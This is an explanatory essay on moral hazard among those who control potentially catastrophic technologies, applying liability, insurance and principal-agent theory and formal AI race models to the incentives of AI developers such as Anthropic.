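# Moral hazard among those who control potentially catastrophic technologies

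## What moral hazard means when the loss could be catastrophic

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, because someone else will bear part of the loss and cannot fully observe or control the choice. Insurers coined the phrase in the nineteenth century with careless or dishonest policyholders in mind. The same problem arises with technologies that could do very great damage, such as nuclear plants, deep-water oil wells and advanced AI models. The firm or state that decides how to develop or use such a technology (its controller) often keeps most of the gain from pressing ahead, while much of the loss from a disaster would fall on others.

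Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. In its registration statement, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also told them that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry, in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, based on the number of outstanding shares reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

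Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company of that size could release a model that would earn it $20 billion and that carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. Weighted by its probability, the damage comes to $100 billion, five times the profit. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, though, so their share of that expected damage is only $11 billion, and for them the release is a good bet. The other $89 billion falls on people who may never have used the model. (The sum leaves out whatever customers and the public gain from the release, which could be large and would count in its favour.)

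Victims would recover far less than $1.1 trillion, because the disaster would wipe out most of a company's market value. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and commitments of about $895.4 billion to future purchases and leases. The fall in market value would not compensate anyone, but it would hurt the owners and so might still deter them.

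### From fire insurance to hidden action

Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traces the term to fire insurers, who used it to mean a mixture of bad character and temptation. McCaffrey (2016), in *The Morals of Moral Hazard*, describes their standard worry that a policyholder might burn down his own property, or take less care to prevent a fire, because the insurer would pay. Insurers applied the term to people as well as to situations.

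Economists adopted the term "moral hazard" and dropped most of its reproach. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the exchange that launched the modern field. In 1963, Kenneth Arrow asked why the market did not offer complete insurance against medical costs. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete insurance might not be desirable. Insured patients ask for more treatment because they pay little of its cost, which is spread over everyone else with the same insurance. Pauly called this a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Arrow accepted the point about complete insurance, but McCaffrey quotes his reply that Judas Iscariot had also made a tidy profit, by which he meant that behaviour is not blameless just because it is rational.

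Both sides of that exchange apply to dangerous technology. A controller can run an excessive risk without malice, just by responding to the costs it faces. A controller with scruples may also take more care than those costs alone would lead it to take. Arrow thought that societies limit moral hazard partly through moral rules and relations of trust.

Economists also distinguish moral hazard before an accident from moral hazard after it. A developer that skips a safety test makes an accident more likely, while one that delays shutting down a faulty system makes the accident worse. Either is moral hazard if the developer would have acted differently with its own money at stake.

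Moral hazard is a form of the principal-agent problem, which Arrow (1984) set out in *The Economics of Agency*. One party, the agent, chooses an action that affects both itself and another party, the principal. The principal decides in advance how the agent's reward will depend on whatever the principal can observe. This is hard because the principal cannot see the action and the outcome depends partly on chance. Without chance, the principal could infer the action from the outcome.

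When disasters are rare, chance makes it especially hard to judge developers' care from their records. If a reckless developer runs a 1% risk of disaster each year and a careful one runs a 0.1% risk, the reckless one still has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with about 99% for the careful one. An outsider who sees only their records can hardly tell them apart.

Arrow extended the principal-agent scheme to accidents between strangers, where the person who does the damage is the agent and the person who suffers it is the principal. He also extended it to pollution, with society as the principal. He admitted that this was an odd use of language. The victim of a collision never hired the driver or set the terms, so courts and legislatures have to set them on the victim's behalf. How well they do this determines how much of the loss the driver bears.

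### Three neighbouring problems

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Moral hazard towards strangers always involves an externality, but many externalities involve no hidden choice. Anyone can measure an airport's noise, for example, and a charge on each noisy flight would largely deal with it. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) show that the traditional results on efficient markets can still hold when people influence their own risk of accidents, so long as others can observe their precautions. At an AI developer, the hidden part would include how hard it looked for dangerous behaviour, which warnings it set aside and how well it guarded the model against theft. A government that could see all this could order the developer to take more care.

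Adverse selection comes from hidden information rather than hidden action. Arrow's example is life insurance, where people who know they are likely to die young buy more cover when everyone is charged the same premium. If an insurer offered every AI developer catastrophe cover at the same price, the developers with private reasons to worry would be the keenest buyers, and the insurer would end up with a risky pool of customers even if the cover changed nobody's conduct. Better screening of applicants would help with this problem but would do little about a developer that becomes careless after signing.

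For AI, the most important mistake to avoid is confusing moral hazard with a race. *Who will put on the brakes first?*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, describes a race in which every company may prefer a more cautious industry but none wants to be the only cautious company. One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine a developer with no rivals. If its losses stopped at its own net worth, it would still take too much risk. Conversely, developers in a race might pay in full for their own accidents and still hurry, because a rival would otherwise win. Those developers would have reason to welcome a rule that binds all of them at once, whereas a developer that profits by leaving its losses to others has reason to oppose one.

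Writers on AI often conflate moral hazard with externalities and competitive races. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, uses the phrase "classic moral hazard" for harms that fall on users and the wider community while developers face competitive incentives against precaution. That describes an externality and a race, which may or may not involve moral hazard in the strict sense. Such loose usage goes back at least to 1921, when the economist Frank Knight wrote of "the assumption by one person of the consequences of another person's decisions", which would cover most of what governments and employers do. It has also had political consequences. Baker objects that commentators used the idea against welfare and workers' compensation as though any protection against loss must lead to bad conduct, and he thinks conventional economic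 accounts exaggerate how far real insurance changes behaviour.

The narrower definition is worth keeping because it specifies why someone takes the extra risk. It is easy to show that strangers would bear most of the loss from an AI disaster, but much harder to show that a developer takes more risk for that reason. A company's leaders may press ahead because they sincerely believe the danger is tiny, in which case having to pay more for a disaster they do not expect would change their plans very little.

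### Five ways to escape the loss

Moral hazard does not require an insurance contract. In *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, Arnott and Stiglitz define it to include implicit as well as explicit insurance, so long as the insurance affects the probability of the event. A controller can be implicitly insured in at least five ways, and several may apply at once.

The plainest way to avoid bearing a loss is to be unable to pay for it. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages a court could order, and the part it can't pay does not deter it. A company that could raise $200 billion would in practice pay the same for a $1 trillion disaster as for a $10 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) shows that a standard model of insurance can also model loans with bankruptcy. Bankruptcy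 in effect insures the firm against losses above its assets, and the firm pays no premium.

A liability cap can excuse a company from paying for all the damage it causes, even if it has the money. Legislatures have set caps for nuclear accidents and oil spills. For AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) restates a proposal to make developers' liability strict, limited and exclusive for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A developer would owe damages even if it had taken reasonable care, but only up to a cap. This combination strengthens the motive to prevent accidents that cost less than the cap, but adds no motive to prevent damage beyond it.

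Insurance makes clients less careful only when the insurer pays without monitoring them. An insurer that inspects its client, raises the premium for bad practice and leaves the client to pay the first part of any loss may make the client more careful than it would be uninsured. A client with complete cover and no inspections has no financial reason to avoid an accident. For AI developers, this seems at present the least important of the five. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), relaying the Financial Times, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at no more than $300 million, on disputed figures, when the company had raised $60 billion from investors. Insurers have been pulling back since then. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability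 policies across 49 US states by mid-2026. Some older policies have no such exclusion and may cover AI losses that nobody priced, which is closer to complete cover without inspection. The very largest losses, though, have no insurer, so the problem there is again inability to pay.

The state may also pay. A backstop is a promise or expectation that it will cover losses above some level, and the expectation alone can encourage risk-taking. For example, a bank that governments seem unable to let fail can gamble without bearing all the potential losses. A fair objection is that rescues usually come after shareholders have lost a great deal, so the hope of one may tempt them less than critics suppose. A government can also become a backstop by compensating victims out of decency and never recovering the money from whoever caused the harm. We can only guess whether governments would rescue a large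 AI developer, but the failure of a company that has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars would hurt those suppliers too.

Finally, the organisation may bear the loss while the person who made the decision does not. Arrow noted that shareholders cannot observe in detail whether managers are deciding well. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may have left by the time the damage appears, and a court order against the company then comes too late to change the decision. Unlike hired managers, founders with large holdings would lose their own wealth in a collapse. Anthropic's co-founders accepted limits on selling their shares for up to a year after the listing. This ties their wealth to the company in the near term, but the limits would have expired before a disaster some years later.

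### Few decide and many are exposed

Anthropic's voting rules show how few people can control a company's decisions. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a single share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A company whose members are initially the seven co-founders holds that share. A trust with five trustees elects most of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, which removes the temptation of profit but does not make them bear the losses from a disaster. Public shareholders cannot outvote either group, and people who own no shares have no vote.

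Control of a potentially catastrophic technology creates risk concentration, in which a few people have the power to take a risk that very many are exposed to. Investors in the developer at least chose their financial exposure, can lose only the money they put in, and can spread their money across many other shares. The rest of the public has none of these protections. Diversification works when losses strike at different times, but a worldwide disaster strikes everyone at once, including whoever was supposed to compensate the others. Buying shares in the developer as a hedge fails for the same reason. A nervous passenger can opt out of flying, but someone who has never used an AI model is as exposed as its best customer to a cyberattack that the model makes possible.

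The people who control a technology can also be harmed by it, which complicates the argument. If a disaster killed everyone, the founder of the company that caused it would die too, and neither a liability cap nor bankruptcy could prevent that. The controllers' own deaths would be a tiny fraction of the total harm, so they still would not bear all of it, but most people don't need a financial incentive to avoid dying. Ordinary moral hazard is therefore likely to matter most for disasters in the middle range, which cost more than the company can pay but do not ruin the people who run it. A gamble with human extinction needs some further explanation, such as optimism about the odds or the belief that a rival would take the same gamble anyway.

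Some differences between states and firms as controllers reduce moral hazard, while others increase it. A state can tax and borrow, so it can pay for much larger losses, and many of the people it endangers are its own citizens, who may be able to vote the government out. But the state also writes the liability rules, often restricts lawsuits against itself, can keep a dangerous programme secret on grounds of national security, and has no regulator above it. Foreigners harmed by the programme have no vote there and may find no court that will hear them. The officials who approved the programme seldom pay anything themselves, so they can be more insulated from the harm to others than decision-makers in any company.

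Formal models can show what follows from assumptions about who pays for a loss, but not whether those assumptions hold. Natural experiments, in which a change in law affects some firms and not others, can measure how conduct shifts when the payer changes, though so far only for losses well short of catastrophe. Case histories can trace how particular decisions were made but rarely reveal what would have happened under other rules. Laboratory experiments can isolate one incentive at small stakes. The record of AI developers can establish what they did, but no one has yet separated the effects of the different pressures they were under.

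## How limited exposure to loss weakens care: the theory of a single actor

The simplest model of moral hazard towards strangers has one firm with no rivals, and victims who cannot protect themselves. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out this model for a firm under strict liability, which must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful.

### When the firm stops taking care

Let x stand for the cost of the care the firm takes, p(x) for the probability of an accident given that care, and L for the loss if an accident happens. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar does less good than the last. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

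x + p(x)L,

which is the cost of care plus the expected loss. Up to that level, each extra dollar of care takes more than a dollar off the expected loss. Beyond it, each extra dollar takes off less than a dollar.

Now suppose that the firm has assets w. If L is larger than w, the victims can collect only w, so the firm minimises

x + p(x) min(L, w),

where min(L, w) means the smaller of the two. Say that w is a tenth of L. At the level of care that is best for society, the last dollar of care takes a dollar off the expected loss but saves the firm only ten cents. The firm will have stopped earlier, at the point where a dollar of care takes ten dollars off the expected loss, because that is where it saves the firm exactly one dollar.

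Shavell proves that the firm takes less care the fewer assets it has, and takes none if its assets are low enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability.

Low assets also distort the decision whether to operate at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it could never pay more than $100 million of them.

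### A worked example

Suppose a firm has assets of $100 billion and could cause an accident with losses of $1,000 billion. The firm would gain $9 billion by operating, with a 1% chance of causing the accident. A precaution costing $3 billion would cut that chance to 0.5%.

The precaution costs 3 and lowers society's expected loss by 5, from 10 to 5. The firm should operate only if it takes the precaution, because operating is worth 9 − 3 − 5 = 1 to society with it and 9 − 10 = −1 without it.

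The firm can lose only 100, so its own expected loss is 1 without the precaution and 0.5 with it. The precaution saves the firm 0.5 but costs it 3. The firm expects to earn 9 − 1 = 8 without the precaution and 9 − 3 − 0.5 = 5.5 with it. It therefore operates without the precaution, although society would be better off if it did not operate at all.

The firm would take the precaution only if half a percent of its potential loss were at least 3, which requires a potential loss of at least 600. With assets of 200 or 500, it would behave as it does with 100. In Shavell's model, care rises gradually with assets because the firm can choose any level of care, but when a safety measure is all-or-nothing, a moderate increase in exposure may not change the firm's behavior.

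The firm in the example still has some interest in safety. It would pay up to 0.5 to halve the risk, whereas society would pay up to 5. An inspector who saw it taking many cheap precautions might conclude that it was careful, even though it neglected those that cost between 0.5 and 5.

If the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, operating would cost society 44 even with the precaution. The firm ought to close in that case, but none of its own figures would change.

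A negligence rule, which makes the firm pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, gives it a stronger motive to take the precaution. If a court would treat skipping the precaution as negligent, taking it would free the firm from liability altogether instead of halving the chance of having to pay. An exposure of 300 would then be enough to make the firm take it. With assets of 100, the firm would still skip the precaution and earn 8 rather than 6. The rule also works only if the court can find out afterwards what the firm did.

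Shavell's formula treats care as an effort that leaves the firm's wealth intact, so it needs a qualification when the firm pays for care out of its assets. Victims can then collect only w − x. The firm would have lost the money spent on care anyway in an accident, so a dollar of care costs it only 1 − p(x) dollars. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, citing work by the economist Randolph Beard, notes that a firm with low assets could in theory even take too much care. The effect matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the example, it reduces the firm's net cost of the precaution from 2.5 to 2.485.

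Shavell also assumes that victims cannot seize the gain from operating. If they could, the firm would stand to lose 109 rather than 100, which is still far short of 600.

### Insurance and the hope of a rescue

The table repeats the example for a firm that must buy full insurance at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout, and for a firm that expects the state to save half of its assets after an accident.

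| Arrangement | Firm's return without the precaution | Firm's return with it | What the firm does | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 8 | 5.5 | Operates without the precaution | −1 |
| Full cover, premium reflects care | −1 | 1 | Operates with the precaution | 1 |
| Full cover, insurer cannot see care | −1 | −4 | Does not operate | 0 |
| Expected rescue of half the firm's assets | 8.5 | 5.75 | Operates without the precaution | −1 |

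An insurer that can observe the precaution charges the firm 5 if it takes the precaution and 10 if it doesn't. These premiums equal society's expected losses, so the firm faces the same sums as society and makes the right choice. It needs enough money to pay the premium, but it does not need assets of 1,000. Partial cover can also work. Shavell shows that when the insurer observes care, the firm behaves as though it stood to lose the amount of its cover plus the assets it has left after paying the premium. About 500 of cover would therefore give this firm the 600 it needs to have at stake.

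The firm would not choose to buy such cover, because full cover would reduce its return from 8 to 1. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell proves that a firm that cares only about its average return never buys cover if its assets are smaller than the possible loss. Even a firm that dislikes risk buys none if its assets are low enough.

An insurer that cannot see whether a firm takes the precaution expects a fully covered firm to skip it, so it charges a premium of 10. In the example, the firm then closes, because its gain of 9 does not cover the premium. Closure is better for society than careless operation but worse than careful operation. If the gain were 11, the firm would pay the premium and operate carelessly.

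Compulsory insurance of this kind therefore makes the firm take the full expected loss into account when it decides whether to operate, but removes any care it would have taken to protect its own assets. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million in assets and a compulsory policy for $1 billion. It might skip safety inspections and staff training that it would have paid for if the $200 million had been at risk.

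An expected rescue is like free cover from an insurer that does not monitor the firm. If the firm expects to keep half of its assets after an accident, the precaution is worth only 0.25 to it, and no premium discourages it from operating. A rescue that compensated the victims but wiped out the shareholders would leave the firm's figures at 8 and 5.5, so the effect of a rescue depends on whom it protects. Shavell notes a similar problem in banking, where economists often assume that governments insure deposits at a price that does not depend on how much risk each bank takes. Such pricing gives banks a reason to make risky loans.

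### Care that nobody can see

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks how well a contract can work when the principal sees only the payoff and not the agent's effort. A flat wage would protect the agent from bad luck but give it no reason to make an effort. Pay that depends on the payoff rewards effort but exposes the agent to luck, and an agent that dislikes risk will accept this only for extra pay. The best contract is a compromise between the two, and Holmström proves, under fairly general assumptions, that it is worse than what the parties could achieve if the principal saw the effort. In one of his numerical examples, a machine repairman makes half the effort he would if observed.

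Holmström also proves that the principal can improve the contract by using any signal that provides information about effort beyond what the payoff reveals. If such a signal is free, it is worth using however noisy it is. This matters for rare disasters, because an insurer can learn much more from inspection records, test results and near misses than from a clean record.

Holmström assumes that the agent dislikes risk, because otherwise the problem has an easy solution. The principal can let the agent keep the whole payoff, good or bad, in return for a fixed fee, and the agent will then take the right amount of care without anyone watching. This works only if the agent can pay for the bad outcomes. A company with many diversified shareholders may be nearly indifferent to risk, but it could still be unable to pay, like the firm in the worked example, which is 900 short.

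Limited assets also rule out a harsher solution. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how the economist James Mirrlees showed that, under certain assumptions, a principal can get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome by punishing only extremely bad results, but extremely severely. Such a punishment is impossible for a firm that has only 100 to lose. An outsider therefore has more need to observe directly how careful the firm is when the firm cannot pay for the damage.

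Owners also face a hidden-action problem with their employees. Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees who have one task that is easy to measure and another that is hard to measure. Strong rewards for the first draw effort away from the second. Holmström thinks this probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because the company pushed for measurable results from exploration and could not easily check how strictly people followed safety rules. One remedy is to weaken the reward for the measurable task. Without a remedy like this, even owners who would pay for all the damage from a disaster might not get the care they wanted.

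### Why a firm near failure gambles

A firm's exposure to loss can shrink just because the firm is losing money. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed the costs of conflicts of interest that arise when a firm borrows. In one such conflict, shareholders of a heavily indebted firm can profit from a gamble that lowers the firm's total value.

Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and debts of 98, so its shares are worth 2. It can take a gamble with a 40% chance of raising its assets to 130 and a 60% chance of cutting them to 60. On average, the gamble loses 12. But the shareholders would have 32 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of 12.8, which is more than six times what they have now. The lenders would recover about 75 on average, instead of 98. If the firm's debts were only 20, the shareholders would turn the gamble down, because it would reduce their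 stake from 80 to an average of 68.

Limited exposure to loss also weakens shareholders' incentive to invest in safety. If their stake is worth $2 billion, that is the most they can lose in an accident, so cutting the chance of one by half a percentage point is worth only $10 million to them. A delay for more testing might also bankrupt a failing firm, though a healthy one could survive it.

Lenders can partly protect themselves by charging more interest or writing limits on risk into the loan. Strangers have no contract with the firm, so they can do neither. Managers may be more cautious than shareholders would like because they would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy. But once the firm is likely to fail anyway, caution does little to protect those jobs.

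### Controllers who would die too

Fear of dying should keep controllers from running large risks of extinction, at least if they believe the risks are large. Most people would refuse almost any amount of money to take a one-in-ten chance of dying.

But people accept small risks of death all the time, for pay or convenience, so in practice they put a finite value on their own survival. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. Its founder might reasonably see that as just another of the small risks of ordinary life, but across eight billion people it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

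In Shavell's terms, fear of death adds to the controllers' exposure, but the amount it adds does not grow with the number of other people at risk. Suppose a hundred people run the firm in the worked example, the accident would kill them all, and each values their own life at $1 billion. Their deaths would add 100 to the firm's existing exposure of 100. The total of 200 is still well below 600, so they would skip the precaution. If the accident would kill everyone else as well, the loss to society would be far greater than 1,000, but the controllers' exposure would still be 200.

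Fear of death does nothing to prevent disasters that the controllers expect to survive. A cyberattack that shut down power grids on another continent could do 1,000 of damage without injuring any of the directors. In such cases the threat of prison is a closer substitute for personal danger, and Shavell mentions it as a way to deter people whose assets are too small for the risk of losing them to be enough.

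### Reputation, staff and conscience

The formula leaves out several things that restrain real firms. In the worked example, the firm gains a net 2.5 by skipping the precaution, so any additional cost of skipping it above 2.5 would change the firm's decision.

Damage to a firm's reputation can cost it more than legal penalties. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, but Holmström judges that the damage to its reputation was by far the biggest cost.

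Reputation is most effective when the victims are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Shavell points out that firms have a motive to reduce risks to customers because they may be able to charge more for a safer product. Strangers have no comparable influence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews research in which reputation becomes less effective as competition increases. Reputation adds to what a firm can lose, but the loss is still limited, because a bankrupt firm has no further use for its reputation, whether the damage was 200 or 1,000.

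Staff can put pressure on a firm before any accident happens. If skipping the precaution made engineers resign, and replacing them cost more than 2.5, the firm would take the precaution whatever its assets were. This works only if the engineers know what the firm is skipping and are hard to replace. Engineers who own shares in the firm have some of the same reasons to keep quiet as other shareholders.

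Conscience can become more effective as the possible disaster gets larger. Suppose the controllers count each dollar that strangers lose as some fraction of a dollar of their own. In the worked example, they would take the precaution if they counted it as at least 56 cents. If the possible loss were 10,000, just over five cents would be enough, and at just over eleven cents they would close the operation, as society would want. So even mildly conscientious controllers might act well when the possible loss is largest, which is when liability has the least effect.

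Conscience offers limited protection, for two reasons. In Holmström's model, employees may feel a "moral dislike" for manipulating their performance figures, but strong enough rewards lead them to do it anyway. The effect of conscience also depends on what the controllers believe about the risk. If they thought the chance of the accident was only 0.1%, and that the precaution would halve it, they would value the precaution at 0.5 even if they counted strangers' losses in full, and they would skip it.

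## What models of AI races add: shared hazard and the contest to be first

The firm in Shavell's model has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the first formal model of a race between AI developers.

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

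Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and a safety level of 0.3, for example, it would lose to a rival that cut its own safety almost to zero. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses a safety level of a half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

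With five teams, the chance of disaster is 83% if they can see each other's capabilities and 80% if they can't. More teams make the race more dangerous here because the leader is usually less far ahead. Seeing each other's capabilities makes it more dangerous because close races are common, and a leader that can see a rival just behind it gives up nearly all its safety precautions.

Both results depend on how much the teams dislike losing. If a team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could keep twice as much safety with the same lead. But no team in the model shifts its own losses onto others. A team that causes a disaster gets nothing, and it takes the risk only because of the contest to be first, the part of a race where one developer's gain is another's loss.

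### Racing for a prize with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts them from safety to speed, which makes AGI more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

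They also identify a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose two firms are racing to build AGI. In this example, with invented numbers, AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that would cost each firm 40, and otherwise earns the winner 10. Winning is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 to a firm, while losing to its rival is worth −0.3 × 40 = −12. Both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if they expect someone to build it, each would rather win.

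Making the disaster worse does not deter firms from trying to win. If every firm stood to lose 400 in a disaster, winning the race would be worth −113 and losing it −120, so winning would still be better by 7. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for the timing of deployment. The risk appears in every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision, whatever the size of the catastrophe.

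This cancellation assumes that holding back changes only which firm causes the disaster. If holding back also made a disaster less likely, for example by giving safety research time to catch up, the size of the possible loss would matter again. The other 2026 models assume that it does make a disaster less likely, and firms in them have more reason to hold back.

### A hazard that every developer shares

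*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical model of a race between three developers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, each devotes half to capability research and 5% to safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

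The hazard rate is the chance per month that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. In the model, it equals

[h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model, Ḟ is how fast that capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

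Going slower therefore gives developers more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but it also exposes them for longer to models that are already dangerous. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge matters more. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add to the danger, and even developers acting together would have no reason to slow down.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the total hazard over the whole takeoff period, and the probability of a disaster is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%. The hazard is shared because any one of the three developers can trigger a disaster that would destroy what all of them stand to gain.

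A developer that slows down arrives later but reduces the cumulative hazard. Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce that hazard before the developer accepts it. Suppose first that a common rule limits all three developers to the same pace, set in their joint interest. One of them will win the prize whatever the pace, so arriving a month earlier only brings the same gains forward, which is worth 0.25% at the assumed discount rate. The three would therefore accept another month of delay whenever it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

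A developer in a race also counts its chance of winning. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, and the prize makes up half of what the three developers stand to gain. Together, these assumptions make each month of speed worth another 2.5% to the developer, so its total gain is 2.75%. But it bears only a third of the hazard its speed adds. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if that month cuts the hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. In general, the required cut is

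Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total gains.

The required cut is 33 times as large in the race as under the common rule because developers compete to be first and because each ignores the two-thirds of its added hazard that falls on the others. Gan calls this second cause the hazard externality. The table shows the effect of removing either cause or both. The last column does the same for a less dangerous technology, with two figures calculated from the shares that Gan reports.

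| What drives the developers | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if full speed carries 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (the race) | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
| Contest only | 2.75 points | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% | about 8% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | about 10% |
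| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | about 6% | about 4% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research, but takeoff still finishes within six years because computing power doubles every six months in the model. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best possible outcome would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of disaster.

Gan also gives a lower chance of disaster under a common rule, 4.1%, but this assumes that every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety. Under the same assumption, the chance of disaster in a race falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if racing developers did not respond to the extra safety by speeding up. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, speeding up cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. An agreement that audits safety but does not limit speed, like the White House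 accord of September 2026, does not remove the motive to speed up.

### How much of the race the contest explains

The share of the added risk due to the contest depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or 91%. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and then removing the contest lowers it by another 27 points, or 39% of the same gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. When full speed carries a 25% chance of disaster, the contest's shares are 69% and 20%, with an average of 44%.

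The order matters because the two causes, shared hazard and the contest to be first, multiply each other's effects. A developer that bears a third of the hazard will give up a private gain, including a better chance of winning, only for a safety benefit three times as large as it would require if it bore all of the hazard. Neither cause alone would make developers spend close to half of their computing power on capability research.

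These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgement. Gan chose the discount rate and the size of the prize, then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest therefore accounts for any racing that the other forces can't explain. If real developers raced because they thought the danger was much smaller than 75%, the model would wrongly attribute their speed to the contest.

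The contest's share of the gap also depends heavily on the assumed danger. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though these are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier. If the contest is removed first, its share falls to zero as the full-speed risk falls towards 11.8%. Below that level, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make developers use more than half of their computing power for capability research. So someone who thinks the danger is modest can explain the whole race in this model without any contest.

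The model also omits the public's losses from a disaster and the benefits people would miss if better AI arrived later. The common rule in the table is therefore the one that suits the three developers best, and the public might prefer a slower or faster pace. The hazard externality covers only the harm that developers do to one another, so the model can't show how much extra risk they take knowing that the public would bear most of the loss.

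### More competitors, and one that holds back

More developers make the race more dangerous in Gan's main case. Two developers would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, with a 53% chance of disaster. Four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of disaster would rise to 81%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They split a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas each new developer in Gan's model brings its own computing power. Gan's main case assumes that total hazard stays the same when more developers go at the same speed. If each newcomer added to the hazard, each developer might do less research as their number grew, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

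Limiting firms' resources is not always the safer policy. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI less safe.

The two models differ on how rivals react when one developer slows down. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down in response to a small slowdown if the prize is large compared with what each surviving developer would keep anyway, but they speed up if it is smaller. At the numbers Gan uses, a small slowdown has no effect on rivals' pace.

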